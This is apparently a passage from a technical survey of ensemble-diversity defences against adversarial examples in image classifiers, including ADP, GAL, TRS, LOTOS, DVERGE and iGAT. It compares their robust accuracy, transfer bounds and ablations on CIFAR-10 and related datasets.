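| Training | FGSM | BIM | PGD | MIM |
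|---|---|---|---|---|
| On FGSM examples | 39.3% | 19.9% | 24.2% | 24.5% |
| On FGSM examples, with ADP | 56.1% | 25.7% | 26.7% | 30.6% |
| On PGD examples | 43.2% | 27.8% | 32.8% | 32.7% |
| On PGD examples, with ADP | 52.8% | 34.0% | 36.2% | 38.8% |

ADP improved every result, but the iterative attacks again took only ten small steps, and the adversarial training was weak. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, trained three ResNet-20 members only on adversarial examples, at a fixed ε of 8/255. Their ensemble kept 59.2% accuracy at ε = 0.02 under a much stronger PGD attack, but the training lowered its clean accuracy to only 77.2%. ADP's gains of 3 to 6 points under the iterative attacks might not carry over to such an ensemble. Other researchers retested ADP with and without adversarial training in 2025.

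*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* covers thirteen defences, several of which were claimed to work better alongside adversarial training. Many of these combinations turned out less robust than adversarial training alone, which is a general reason for caution. If the attack used in training is too weak to find adversarial examples reliably, the model does not learn to resist stronger ones. The paper did not test ADP with adversarial training.

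Pang and colleagues also proposed a third use for the determinant, which was to filter out attacked images, since they accepted that sufficiently large perturbations would fool the ensemble. They tested this on 1,000 clean CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 adversarial examples, perturbed enough to fool the ensemble almost every time, and reported that it worked. In actual use, the true class would be unknown, so the detector would presumably have to leave out the predicted class instead.

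These attacks were designed only to cause a wrong answer, not to avoid detection. A better-informed attacker could choose a clean image of another class and alter the input until each member's internal activations match those for that image. The members' outputs, and therefore the determinant, would then match too, so the detector would not flag the input. Tramèr and his co-authors found this technique effective against many detectors but did not try it on ADP's.

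### Premises 2 and 3 for diversity on clean inputs

ADP supports premise 2, that a training term can make the members differ, at least as measured by ADP's own determinant. On CIFAR-10 test images, which the members had not trained on, the entropy term alone raised the determinant, and adding the determinant term raised it further.

Premise 3, that such members share fewer adversarial examples, has much weaker support. Diversity on clean images may reduce transfer a little, and ADP's higher accuracy against adversarial examples made on ordinary ensembles is consistent with that. But a transfer rate of 60% to 70% at ε = 0.03 means the members still share most of their weaknesses. The theory covers only clean images, so it gives no reason to expect less transfer.

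## Making the members' input gradients differ

ADP constrains what the members predict on a clean image, but not how those predictions change when an attacker alters it. The gradient of a member's loss with respect to the input describes that change, so several groups have trained ensembles whose members' gradients point in different directions. The angle between the gradients turned out to matter less for robustness than their size and how much they vary around each image.

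### From gradients to transfer

Write ℓ_k(x, y) for member k's loss and g_k for its gradient with respect to x. For a small perturbation δ,

ℓ_j(x + δ, y) ≈ ℓ_j(x, y) + δ · g_j.

Suppose an attacker with an ℓ2 budget takes one step of length ε along member i's gradient. Member i's loss rises by about ε‖g_i‖, and member j's loss changes by about

ε · ‖g_j‖ · cos(g_i, g_j).

The gradient similarity of two members is the cosine of the angle between their input gradients, g_i and g_j. If the cosine is 0.1 and the gradients are equally long, a small attack step along g_i raises member j's loss about a tenth as much as member i's. If the cosine is 0, the step doesn't change member j's loss to first order. With an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker follows the signs of g_i instead, so the cosine is only a rough guide to the change in member j's loss.

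Gradient similarity detects a case that ADP's determinant misses. In the earlier example, the three members had a determinant of 1 but a transfer rate of 100%. Their true-class probabilities all depend on the same weighted sum of pixels, so their gradients are parallel and each pair has a cosine similarity of 1.

The approximation holds only close to x, whereas PGD recomputes the gradient as it moves away. It also covers only an attacker who follows a single member's gradient. An attacker who steps halfway between two orthogonal gradients of equal length raises both losses, each by 71% as much as a direct attack on that member would.

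### The gradient alignment loss

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, train an ensemble to reduce the overlap between its members' adversarial subspaces. A member's adversarial subspace is the set of perturbation directions that fool it, so a perturbation fools several members at once only if it lies where their subspaces overlap. Kariyappa and Qureshi use the alignment of the members' input gradients as a proxy for this overlap, because existing ways of measuring the subspaces were too slow for training or had no usable gradient.

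Their starting point is coherence, the largest cosine between any two members' gradients. A maximum is awkward to minimise by gradient descent, so they replace it with a smooth function, the gradient alignment loss (GAL):

GAL = log Σ_{i<j} exp(cos(g_i, g_j)).

They add GAL, with a weight of 0.5, to the members' average cross-entropy.

This function approximates the maximum only loosely, because cosines vary only between −1 and 1. Five members form ten pairs. If one pair is perfectly aligned and the other nine are orthogonal, GAL is 2.46. If all ten pairs have a cosine of 0.1, it is 2.40. Coherence is 1 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, but GAL differs by only 0.06. In practice, GAL acts much like the average cosine, and a low average provably does not rule out shared weaknesses.

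The activation function also matters because a standard ReLU has zero slope for negative inputs. Many entries of g_k are therefore 0 and provide no training signal for the cosine term. Kariyappa and Qureshi used Leaky ReLU, which keeps a small slope for negative inputs.

They tested only black-box attacks, made on a separately trained five-member ensemble with the same architecture. With five ResNet-20 members on CIFAR-10, accuracy was:

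| Training | Clean | Iterative attack, ε = 0.03 | With momentum, ε = 0.03 | With momentum, ε = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.9% | 8.6% | 10.2% | 6.3% |
| GAL | 84.0% | 67.7% | 50.0% | 11.7% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 87.9% | 79.6% | 66.5% | 30.5% |
| Both | 84.7% | 79.7% | 74.1% | 47.4% |

Ensemble adversarial training, in which the members learn from adversarial examples made on a fixed, pre-trained network, did better than GAL and reduced clean accuracy less. Part of GAL's gain may come from noise. Kariyappa and Qureshi trained the GAL ensembles on both clean images and images with added Gaussian noise, and did not report a control trained with the noise but without GAL.

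*TRS* retested GAL with three members and found that it resisted black-box attacks much better than white-box ones. At ε = 0.01, GAL kept 74.6% accuracy on adversarial examples generated against ordinary ensembles, compared with 10.0% for ordinary training, but only 8.3% under 50-step white-box PGD. GAL therefore seems to make the members' weaknesses different from those of ordinary networks without removing them.

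### The share of directions that harm every member

In *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks*, Adam and Speciel (2020) proposed the gradient diversity rating, the share of directions in input space that lower every member's confidence in the true class at once, averaged over test inputs. A lower rating means more diversity. Pairwise cosines don't measure this share directly.

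For two members whose gradients form an angle θ, the share of input directions that have a positive dot product with both gradients is (π − θ)/(2π). It is 0.5 if the gradients are parallel, 0.25 if they are orthogonal and 0 if they are opposite. For K orthogonal gradients, the share is 1/2^K. With five or more members there is no simple formula, and Adam and Speciel suggest estimating the share by sampling random directions.

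In their histogram, the share for ordinary three-member MNIST ensembles ran from roughly 0.15 to 0.3. This is above the 0.125 that would result from the nearly orthogonal gradients they expected of independently trained members. For three gradients, the share equals 1/8 plus 1/(4π) times the sum of arcsin(cosine) over the three pairs. The measured shares therefore correspond to a typical cosine of about 0.1 to 0.7, so ordinary members have directions of attack in common. Training against gradient alignment brought the share below about 0.05.

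Adam and Speciel also object to pairwise cosine losses for large ensembles. With K members, such a loss is lowest when the gradients point as far apart as possible, with a cosine of −1/(K − 1) between every pair. This cosine is −0.5 for three members but −0.05 for 21, so the optimal gradients get closer to orthogonal as the ensemble grows.

A low rating does not guarantee robustness, because it does not measure how strong each member is. Adam and Speciel compare three ordinary networks, with an expected rating of about 0.125, to three copies of one adversarially trained network, with a rating of 0.5. The copies could well be harder to fool despite their higher rating. In experiments on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, ensembles with lower ratings tended to resist attack better, but PGD with a large budget often succeeded whatever the rating. Adam and Speciel counted an attack as successful only if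 all the members gave the same wrong answer, a stricter condition than fooling their averaged prediction.

### Bounds on transfer

*TRS* proves a lower and an upper bound on the probability that an attack on member i transfers to member j, both for ℓ2 perturbations of length at most ε. The bounds depend on how similar the two members' gradients are and on how quickly those gradients change. Let κ be a number such that moving the input by a distance d never changes either gradient by more than κd, so that members are smooth when κ is small.

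For a targeted attack towards a wrong class t, the lower bound, rearranged slightly, is

P(transfer) ≥ (1 − a) − (r_i + r_j) − [ε(1 + a) − p_i(1 − a)]/(ε − n_j) − [ε(1 − a)/(ε − n_j)] · √(2 − 2S_min).

- a is the share of inputs on which the attack fails against member i.
- r_i and r_j are the two members' error rates on clean inputs.
- S_min is the lowest cosine between the members' gradients over all inputs and labels.
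- p_i is the distance that every successful attack is certain to move along the direction that lowers member i's loss on class t fastest. It is the smallest value, over inputs, of [ℓ_i(x, t) − m_i − κε²/2]/‖∇ℓ_i(x, t)‖, where m_i is member i's lowest loss on any class at the attacked input.
- n_j is the distance along member j's corresponding direction that is always enough to fool it. It is the largest value of [ℓ_j(x, t) − m_j + κε²/2]/‖∇ℓ_j(x, t)‖.

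The proof compares how far the perturbation moves in each member's gradient direction. A successful attack on member i moves at least p_i in that member's direction. Misalignment between the gradients can make the movement in member j's direction smaller by up to ε√(2 − 2S_min). The attack transfers if that movement is still at least n_j.

If the attack never fails and both members classify every clean input correctly, the bound simplifies to (p_i − n_j − ε√(2 − 2S_min))/(ε − n_j). Since p_i can't exceed ε and n_j is normally positive, the bound is positive only if S_min is above 0.5. Real networks are unlikely to have gradients that similar at the input where their gradients are least similar, so the bound is useful for identifying which quantities matter rather than for estimating how much transfer to expect.

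The upper bound is

P(transfer) ≤ (ℓ̄_i + ℓ̄_j) / (ℓ_min − εB(1 + √((1 + S_max)/2)) − κε²).

- ℓ̄_i and ℓ̄_j are the members' average losses on clean inputs.
- ℓ_min is the smallest loss that either member has on the attacker's target class before the attack.
- B is the largest length of any loss gradient.
- S_max is the highest cosine between the members' gradients.

The bound applies only while the denominator is positive. The square root comes from geometry. If two gradients form an angle θ, any perturbation forms an angle of at least θ/2 with one of them, so it can't raise both losses at the full rate.

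The angle between the gradients has a modest effect. The factor in brackets is 2 when the gradients are parallel and 1.71 when they are orthogonal, so making them orthogonal reduces the term by 15%. Halving their size reduces it by 50%. For example, if the average losses add up to 0.5, ℓ_min is 5, εB is 1 and κ is 0, the bound is 16.7% for parallel gradients and 15.2% for orthogonal ones. If the gradients stay parallel but εB falls to 0.5, the bound is 12.5%.

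Real classifiers rarely satisfy the conditions for this bound either. In the untargeted version, ℓ_min is a minimum over every wrong class and every clean input, so one confidently misclassified image brings it close to 0 and makes the denominator negative. S_max is also a worst case over all inputs, and training on the cosine at a sample of images doesn't control it. Still, the bound gives a reason to reduce gradient size and κ as well as the cosine between gradients.

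### The TRS loss and its ablation

The method that *TRS* proposes, transferability reduced smooth training, adds the following loss for each pair of members:

λ_a · |cos(g_i, g_j)| + λ_b · max over x̂ of (‖∇ℓ_i(x̂, y)‖ + ‖∇ℓ_j(x̂, y)‖).

Unlike GAL, the first term uses the absolute value of the cosine. Minimising the plain cosine would push two gradients towards opposite directions, so whatever helped one member would hurt the other. The second term shortens the gradients at x̂, the point within a set ℓ∞ distance of x where they are longest. Training searches for x̂ with six PGD steps, which makes it slow. One pass through CIFAR-10 took 1,292 seconds, compared with 139 for GAL and 33 for ADP.

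Removing or weakening terms changed the robust accuracy of three ResNet-20 members on CIFAR-10 as follows, with 50 steps and five random starts for PGD:

| Loss terms | FGSM, ε = 0.02 | PGD, ε = 0.01 | PGD, ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle only | 56.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Angle, and gradient length at x only | 35.8% | 15.7% | 0.5% |
| Angle, and longest gradient near x (full TRS) | 44.2% | 50.5% | 15.1% |

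The angle-only ensemble shows clear signs of gradient masking. It had the highest accuracy of the three under single-step FGSM, but its accuracy fell to zero under PGD with half the perturbation size. The angle term had changed the gradient at x, the only gradient FGSM uses, but adversarial examples still existed close by. GAL's 8.3% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.01 is slightly better than the angle-only result, possibly because GAL was trained on noisy images.

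Penalising the gradient only at x left a smaller version of the same gap. The increase from 15.7% to 50.5% came from extending the penalty to the region around x, where PGD searches.

The angle term added little under PGD at ε = 0.02, where training with the smoothness term alone gave 13.8% accuracy, only 1.3 points below full TRS. It helped more in some other tests, raising accuracy from 43.0% to 58.1% under C&W on CIFAR-10, for example, and from 80.7% to 85.1% under PGD on MNIST at ε = 0.15.

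TRS's robustness does not seem to be the result of a weak attack, since running PGD for 1,000 steps instead of 50 lowered accuracy at ε = 0.01 only from 50.5% to 50.2%. But its clean accuracy was 86.7%, compared with 94.1% for ordinary training, and adversarial training was far more effective at the larger budget of ε = 0.02. Of the images an adversarially trained ensemble classified correctly without an attack, it still classified 76.1% correctly under PGD at that budget. Adding TRS raised this to 76.6%.

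### Lipschitz constants and LOTOS

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *LOTOS*, report that smaller gradients increased transfer, although the upper bound suggests they should reduce it. They limited each member's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input. A network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, so they capped each layer's constant at a value C. As C fell, each ResNet-18 member became more robust by itself, but adversarial examples transferred more often between members.

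They explain this with a proposition that if both members' losses have a Lipschitz constant of at most Λ, the gap between their average losses on attacked inputs is at most 2Λε plus the gap on clean inputs. A smaller Λ therefore limits how differently the members can behave under attack. But members can behave alike without failing together. If Λ were 0, no attack could change either loss, and members that classified the clean inputs correctly would both stay correct.

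The two papers also measure transfer differently. *TRS* bounds the joint probability that an attack fools both members. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues measure a conditional probability, the share of successful attacks on member i that also fool member j, so that the strength of the attack on member i would not affect the result. The two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose attacks on ordinary members succeed on 90% of images and 60% of those transfer, so that both members fail on 54% of images. If limiting the layers reduces the success rate to 50% and raises the transfer rate to 80%, both members fail on only 40% of images.

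A selection effect could produce this pattern even if the members' similarity doesn't change. When a member becomes more robust, the attacks that still succeed are mostly on images that were easy to push over a decision boundary, and those images are probably easy to push over the other members' boundaries too.

The LOTOS finding also agrees in direction with the lower bound in *TRS*. For a given gradient similarity, a smaller κ increases p_i and reduces n_j, which raises the guaranteed transfer. Smoothing members whose gradients remain similar can therefore make transfer more certain. However, the finding does not strictly follow from the bound, because the bound depends on κ divided by gradient size, and LOTOS limits gradient size rather than κ. The link is still plausible, because where a ReLU network is locally linear, the curvature of its cross-entropy grows with the square of the logits'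 gradients, so shrinking those gradients should reduce the ratio. But the bound also assumes a fixed attack success rate and is uninformative for most real pairs.

LOTOS, short for layer-wise orthogonalisation for training robust ensembles, keeps the limit on each layer and adds a penalty for similarity between members. Let A and B be the matrices of the same layer in two members, and v_A and v_B the input directions that each magnifies most. The penalty is

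max(0, ‖A v_B‖ − m) + max(0, ‖B v_A‖ − m),

where m is a tolerance. Training thus stops one member from strongly magnifying the direction to which the other is most sensitive. Unlike GAL and TRS, it doesn't need input gradients.

One direction per layer is enough for convolutional layers, according to a theorem for layers with a single channel. All single-channel layers have the same frequency patterns as their special directions, and they magnify neighbouring frequencies by similar amounts, so suppressing one also limits its neighbours. For an input of 1,024 values and a filter of nine, the guarantee covers only about the first 36 directions, after which it is weaker than a trivial bound. In practice, using 15 directions instead of one reduced transfer by less than a percentage point. Applying the penalty to the first layer alone worked about as well as applying it to all convolutional layers,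 so LOTOS can also train members with different architectures.

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues report that the penalty lowered transfer between members by about 20%. They tested whole ensembles only with black-box attacks, using 50-step PGD on separately trained networks. The last two columns below come from a separate set of ResNet-18 ensembles, apparently without batch normalisation, a type of layer that makes the limit on C less accurate:

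| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean, 3 members | Attacked, 3 members | Attacked, 3 members (second set) | Attacked, 9 members (second set) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 30.3% | 16.4% | 17.0% |
| Limited layers (C = 1) | 94.7% | 35.2% | 26.4% | 27.5% |
| LOTOS | 94.6% | 36.3% | 32.2% | 45.1% |

In the first set, the layer limit accounts for 4.9 of the 6.0 points that LOTOS gained, and the remaining 1.1 is close to the variation between runs. The second set is better evidence for diversity, because going from three members to nine added 13 points with LOTOS but only about one without it. One would expect this if the extra members had different weaknesses.

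Combining methods gave mixed results. On CIFAR-10, TRS alone reached 30.8% accuracy under attack, hardly better than ordinary training, although Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues did not tune its settings. TRS with LOTOS reached 41.5%. On CIFAR-100, the combination raised accuracy under attack from 12.3% to 20.7% but lowered clean accuracy from 73.3% to 67.2%. With adversarially trained members, LOTOS raised accuracy from 60.1% to 61.7%, with a standard deviation of about one point. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), a thesis with a chapter on LOTOS, restates the trade-off between robust members and transfer.

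### Diversity in internal features

*Adversarial Defence by Diversified Simultaneous Training of Deep Ensembles* (Huang, Ke and colleagues, 2021) combines a gradient penalty with a method that makes members use different internal features. The penalty, dispersed ensemble gradients (DEG), is the sum of the pairwise cosines between the members' input gradients. The other method, priority diversified dropouts (PDD), acts on the last layer before the output. It sorts units into intervals by how strongly they respond and assigns each member one of the intervals containing the most units. A member keeps units in its own interval with probability 0.9 and all others with probability at most 0.1.

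With three ResNet-18 members on CIFAR-100, accuracy under ten-step PGD at ε = 0.02 was 2.9% for ordinary training, 2.5% for DEG, 22.4% for PDD and 29.9% for both together. DEG's gradient penalty again did not help on its own, and it raised training time per epoch from 54 to 703 seconds. The gains from PDD need testing against a stronger attack, because accuracy with both methods did not reach zero until ε = 0.32, about ten times the usual budget, which suggests that PGD was not converging.

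Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a prediction, can also be used to compare members. Huang and colleagues used them to check their method rather than to train it. On one photograph of a meatloaf, the centres of the regions that different members relied on were 24.7 apart with PDD, 14.3 with ADP and 8.8 with ordinary training. That is only one image, and members that rely on different parts of it may still fail under the same perturbation.

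## Training members on one another's weaknesses

The angle between two members' gradients is only a proxy for how well attacks transfer between them. DVERGE, by Yang and colleagues, tries to reduce transfer directly. During training, it alters images to fool each member and teaches the other members to classify those images correctly. This cut transfer between members to a few per cent, but the ensemble still failed under white-box attack at the usual perturbation budget. Later methods also train members on attacks against themselves or the whole ensemble, and their ablations suggest that most of the robustness comes from this added training.

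### Non-robust features

DVERGE builds on a 2019 conjecture by Ilyas and colleagues that image datasets contain two kinds of useful pattern. Robust features are patterns people recognise, such as the shape of an ear, and they survive small changes to the pixels. Non-robust features also predict the label well, but people can't make sense of them and a small perturbation can change them. Ordinarily trained networks learn both, and separately trained networks tend to learn similar non-robust features, which would explain why adversarial examples transfer between them.

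Adversarial training reduces a network's reliance on non-robust features. Yang and colleagues wanted each ensemble member to keep some of these features, as long as different members kept different ones.

To find the non-robust features that member i relies on, they take two random training images, a target x with label y and a source x_s with label y_s. They then look for an image that stays close to the source but resembles the target in one of the member's hidden layers:

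x′_i = the z that minimises ‖h^i(z) − h^i(x)‖², subject to ‖z − x_s‖∞ ≤ ε,

where h^i(z) is the output of the chosen layer. Suppose the source is a ship and the target is a cat. The result still looks like a ship to a person, but member i processes it much as it would the cat and will probably call it a cat. It is in effect a targeted adversarial example, made by matching a hidden layer instead of raising the loss.

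The diversity of two members is then their average loss when each has to find the target's label in the image made against the other:

d(i, j) = ½ · average of [ℓ_i(x′_j, y) + ℓ_j(x′_i, y)].

If member j also calls the altered ship a cat, its loss on "cat" is low, so the two members share a weakness and d is small.

### The training loop

Rewarding d directly would cause trouble, because a member could raise it without limit by pushing its probability for "cat" towards zero. Yang and colleagues instead train each member to give the altered image its source label, "ship". The loss for member i is

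average of Σ_{j≠i} ℓ_i(x′_j, y_s).

They leave out the usual loss on clean images, since each altered image lies within ε of a clean one with the same label. Training runs as follows:

1. Train all the members on clean images in the ordinary way.
2. At the start of each pass through the data, pick a hidden layer at random.
3. For each batch of targets, draw a second batch of sources and alter it once against each member, using ten PGD steps with momentum.
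4. Update each member in turn on the images altered against the others.

The sum skips j = i, so no member trains on an attack against itself. A member can reach a low loss by relying on non-robust features that the others don't use, and an attacker can still exploit those features. The training images also change as the members do, whereas the ensemble adversarial training that Kariyappa and Qureshi compared with GAL used a fixed source network.

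### Transfer and robust accuracy with DVERGE

As a three-member ensemble trained on CIFAR-10, its diversity rose and adversarial examples transferred less between members, with much of the drop early in training. By the end, 3% to 6% of the adversarial examples that fooled one member at ε = 0.03 also fooled another, compared with 60% to 70% for ADP. With GAL, more than 80% transferred between the first two members.

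The table gives accuracy for three ResNet-20 members under two attacks, black-box examples from ordinary ensembles and 50-step white-box PGD. Yang and colleagues also ran both attacks on ADP.

| Training | Clean | Black-box, ε = 0.01 | Black-box, ε = 0.03 | White-box, ε = 0.01 | White-box, ε = 0.03 | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9% | 9.6% | 0% | 1.1% | 0% | 1.0 |
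| GAL | 88.3% | 76.6% | 39.8% | 9.3% | 0% | 7.5 |
| DVERGE | 91.3% | 83.2% | 51.0% | 37.4% | 2.2% | 10.5 |
| Adversarial training | 77.2% | 76.3% | 73.2% | 69.1% | 48.2% | 11.5 |
| DVERGE and adversarial training | 81.4% | 79.7% | 75.3% | 71.4% | 44.1% | – |

DVERGE beat GAL in every column except training time. Increasing the ensemble to eight members raised its accuracy at ε = 0.03 to 65.0% against black-box attacks and 10.7% against white-box attacks. Weak attacks don't seem to explain these results, since running PGD for 1,000 steps instead of 50 lowered white-box accuracy at ε = 0.01 by no more than 1.2 points.

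The black-box figures depend on the attacker not knowing the defence. When Yang and colleagues made the adversarial examples on other DVERGE ensembles, the accuracy of the three-member ensemble at ε = 0.03 fell from 51.0% to 23.8%.

The budget used to alter the training images strongly affected black-box accuracy. At ε = 0.03, the three-member ensemble's accuracy was 53.2% with a training budget of 0.07 but 4.2% with a budget of 0.03, even though PGD examples still transferred between members only 8% to 10% of the time. The black-box test, which uses examples made on ordinary networks, is stricter than the transfer test because it counts an image only if the ensemble withstands 30 altered versions of it. Even so, the two results contrast sharply, possibly because an attack on a single member exploits that member's easiest weakness, which the others have learned to resist, and misses weaknesses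 that they all still have.

A large training budget could also make an ensemble less robust. In a five-member ensemble trained with a budget of 0.07, 79% of the adversarial examples made against the second member fooled the fourth, and 48% of those made against the fourth fooled the second. White-box accuracy at ε = 0.01 was 42.3%, compared with 48.9% for a training budget of 0.05. Yang and colleagues left the cause to future work.

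### How much the members resist by themselves

DVERGE's members train on a steady supply of adversarial examples, so they might simply become more robust individually. An experiment on the choice of layer suggests that this happens. Yang and colleagues trained ensembles that always matched the same layer, and compared them with the usual random choice:

| Layer matched | Black-box, ε = 0.03 | White-box, ε = 0.01 |
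|---|---|---|
| End of first block | 50.7% | 39.3% |
| End of second block | 50.2% | 36.5% |
| End of third block | 32.8% | 31.0% |
| Output layer | 37.3% | 33.5% |
| Random | 51.0% | 37.4% |

Adversarial examples transferred least between members when DVERGE matched the deep layers. Matching the shallow layers allowed more transfer but made each member noticeably harder to fool directly, and those ensembles were more robust under both kinds of attack. Differences between members therefore can't explain all of DVERGE's gain.

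However, DVERGE behaves differently from adversarial training. At ε = 0.03, the adversarially trained ensemble in the first table had 48.2% white-box accuracy, compared with 2.2% for DVERGE, but DVERGE was 14 points more accurate on clean images. DVERGE's members evidently kept most of their non-robust features.

Combining the two losses gave results between those of each loss alone. With eight members, adding DVERGE to adversarial training raised clean accuracy from 79.4% to 85.0% and black-box accuracy at ε = 0.03 from 74.9% to 76.8%, but lowered white-box accuracy at the same ε from 48.9% to 40.8%. Yang and colleagues explain the drop by the ensemble's fixed capacity, which leaves less room for robust features when the ensemble learns more non-robust ones. Halving the weight on the DVERGE term moved the results back towards those of adversarial training alone.

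### Direct training compared with proxies

A proxy can do as well as DVERGE against a black-box attacker. *PARL* (Alam, Datta and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea behind GAL to hidden layers. For each layer, its pairwise adversarially robust loss sums the input gradients of all the layer's outputs within each member, then takes the cosine between the sums for two members. These cosines are summed over all layers and pairs of members, and the total is added to the ordinary loss with a weight of 0.5. Training needs no adversarial examples.

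Using the first seven convolutional layers of three ResNet-20 members, Alam and colleagues measured the following accuracy on CIFAR-10 under black-box attacks at ε = 0.07, more than twice the usual budget:

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1% | 21.9% | 1.6% |
| GAL | 91.2% | 22.8% | 7.6% |
| DVERGE | 91.7% | 28.9% | 9.7% |
| PARL | 91.1% | 28.4% | 15.7% |

Alam and colleagues trained every ensemble with Adam, whereas Yang and colleagues used a different optimiser for DVERGE, so the comparison may not show DVERGE at its best. On CIFAR-100, PARL raised accuracy under PGD from 5.4% to 21.5% but lowered clean accuracy from 70.9% to 67.5%. Constraining only three layers lowered clean accuracy less but gave much less protection. Under white-box attack, PARL was only marginally better than the other ensembles, and Alam and colleagues call its robustness there "still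 quite low".

In a similar white-box test at ε = 0.01, TRS had 50.5% accuracy and DVERGE had 37.4%, though TRS had lower clean accuracy.

Direct training achieves low transfer under the attack that matters, whereas ADP and GAL changed their own measures of diversity and left most of the transfer in place. It also works for members with different architectures, because an altered image can go into any network, while PARL compares members layer by layer. The drawback is training time, since DVERGE took about five times as long to train as ADP (2.0 hours) and nearly as long as adversarial training. Adversarial training gives far more white-box robustness, but the user must accept lower clean accuracy.

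### Secure and insecure sets

*Improving Ensemble Robustness by Collaboratively Promoting and Demoting Adversarial Robustness* (Bui, Le and colleagues, 2021) divides the inputs within ε of an image x into a secure set, which a given member classifies correctly, and an insecure set, which it misclassifies. If two members both classify an input correctly, so does their average, so the ensemble's insecure set lies inside the union of the members' insecure sets.

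Bui and colleagues take this as a reason to make the insecure sets overlap as little as possible. But for two sets of a given size, less overlap makes the union larger. Their lemma therefore supports shrinking each member's insecure set, but not separating the sets. Separation helps only if the member that is right on an input outweighs the one that is wrong.

Their loss addresses that too. Write x^i for an adversarial example against member i. Member k trains on clean images, on its own adversarial examples x^k, and on every other member's x^i in one of two ways:

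- If member k already classifies x^i correctly, it trains to keep doing so ("promoting").
- If it gets x^i wrong, it trains towards a uniform prediction, so that its mistake carries little weight in the average ("demoting").

In practice the loss blends the two according to F^k_y(x^i), the probability that member k gives the true class.

Bui and colleagues also ran a version without promoting or demoting, in which each member trains only on clean images and attacks against itself. They compared both with adversarial training of the ensemble as a single model. Accuracy under AutoAttack, at ε = 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for CIFAR-100, was:

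| Dataset and members | Ensemble trained as one model | Each member trained on its own attacks | With promoting and demoting |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 | 25.0% | 29.2% | 29.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 3 | 25.5% | 31.5% | 31.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 2 | 15.1% | 22.0% | 21.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 3 | 15.8% | 26.1% | 25.9% |

Almost all the gain came from adversarial training of each member. Promoting and demoting changed accuracy by less than a point, within sampling error for the 1,000 images tested. They added up to 2.5 points under 100-step PGD, but that is the weaker test. Bui and colleagues credit the simpler version's success to diversity, since each member sees different adversarial examples. Another possible reason is that the single-model baseline trains on the averaged prediction, which Jeffares and colleagues found to be worse than training members separately, even without an attacker.

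Too much disagreement removed almost all the robustness. With promoting switched off and demoting at five times its usual weight, a two-member ensemble reached 86.0% clean accuracy but only 0.2% under AutoAttack, although each member still trained on attacks against itself. Its accuracy was 26.1% under PGD, which uses the model's gradients, and 5.3% under SPSA, which doesn't. When a gradient-free attack succeeds more often than a gradient-based one, it is a warning sign of gradient masking.

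Attacks also transferred more between members of the full method's ensemble than between members of a less robust rival, a version of ADP with adversarial training. Bui and colleagues measured transfer by the accuracy gap between the attacked member and the other member, with a smaller gap meaning more transfer. The gap averaged about 17 points for their ensemble and 30 for ADP, yet their ensemble was more accurate under PGD, at 45.5% compared with 42.9%. Its gap was smaller mainly because its members were more accurate under direct attack, at about 42% compared with 32%. Accuracy on transferred examples was similar, at about 58% and 62%. Bui and colleagues concluded that an ensemble can't withstand white-box attacks unless its members withstand direct ones.

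### Sharing out the attacks on the ensemble

Deng and Mu's method, interactive global adversarial training (iGAT), fine-tunes an existing ensemble on attacks against its average prediction, and gives each new adversarial example to just one member. It ranks the members from highest to lowest by the probability they assign to the true class, then draws one at random, with the chance halving at each step down the ranking. With eight members, the top-ranked member gets the example about half the time. Each member therefore trains mostly on attacks it already classifies relatively well, whereas DVERGE trains a member on examples that fool the others.

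A second term applies when the ensemble is wrong, and penalises the highest probability that any member gives to a wrong class. (The printed formula takes the maximum over all classes, which would also penalise a member for being confidently right.)

With eight ResNet-20 members on CIFAR-10, iGAT raised ADP's accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 from 35.5% to 40.4%, and DVERGE's from 39.2% to 39.5%. On CIFAR-100, it raised DVERGE's accuracy from 17.3% to 18.6% but lowered that of CLDL, which combines output and gradient diversity, from 15.5% to 14.4%. The starting ensembles had probably already been adversarially trained, because plain DVERGE with eight members had only 10.7% accuracy under PGD at almost the same ε.

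Deng and Mu varied the sharing rule for ADP and measured accuracy under 20-step PGD:

| Version | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|
| ADP without iGAT | 39.6% |
| Example usually goes to the weakest member | 41.3% |
| Example goes to a random member | 42.6% |
| Example always goes to the best member | 44.2% |
| iGAT without the penalty on wrong classes | 42.3% |
| Full iGAT | 46.3% |

Random sharing accounts for a little under half of the gain, and favouring the better-placed members accounts for the rest. This is the best evidence among these methods that dividing the work between members helps, though it comes only from PGD.

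The ablation does not include an ensemble of the same size trained with plain adversarial training. Deng and Mu compare iGAT only with a single ResNet-18, which kept 38.3% accuracy. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained ensemble of eight ResNet-20 networks kept 48.9% under 50-step PGD at ε = 0.03. This is higher than iGAT's result, but the ensemble's clean accuracy was lower, at 79.4% compared with 85.0% for iGAT.

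### The error-reduction theorem

Deng and Mu motivate iGAT with a theorem about ambiguous pairs. An ambiguous pair is two inputs from different classes that are so close that a network's probability for any class differs between them by at most 1/J, where J is greater than 2. They assume that whenever a network classifies an input correctly, it gives the correct class a probability of at least 0.5 + 1/J. If the network classifies one input in the pair correctly, it must then give that same class a probability of at least 0.5 on the other input, so it gets the other input wrong.

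Two such networks can do better together. Suppose J = 5 and there are two classes, A and B, with one input from each. On the input from class A, the first network gives A a probability of 0.75 and the second gives it 0.4. On the input from class B, the second network gives B 0.75 and the first gives it 0.4. Each network gets only one input right, but their average gets both right, with a probability of 0.575 for the correct class each time. This works because each network is more confident when it is right than the other is when it is wrong, which the theorem also assumes.

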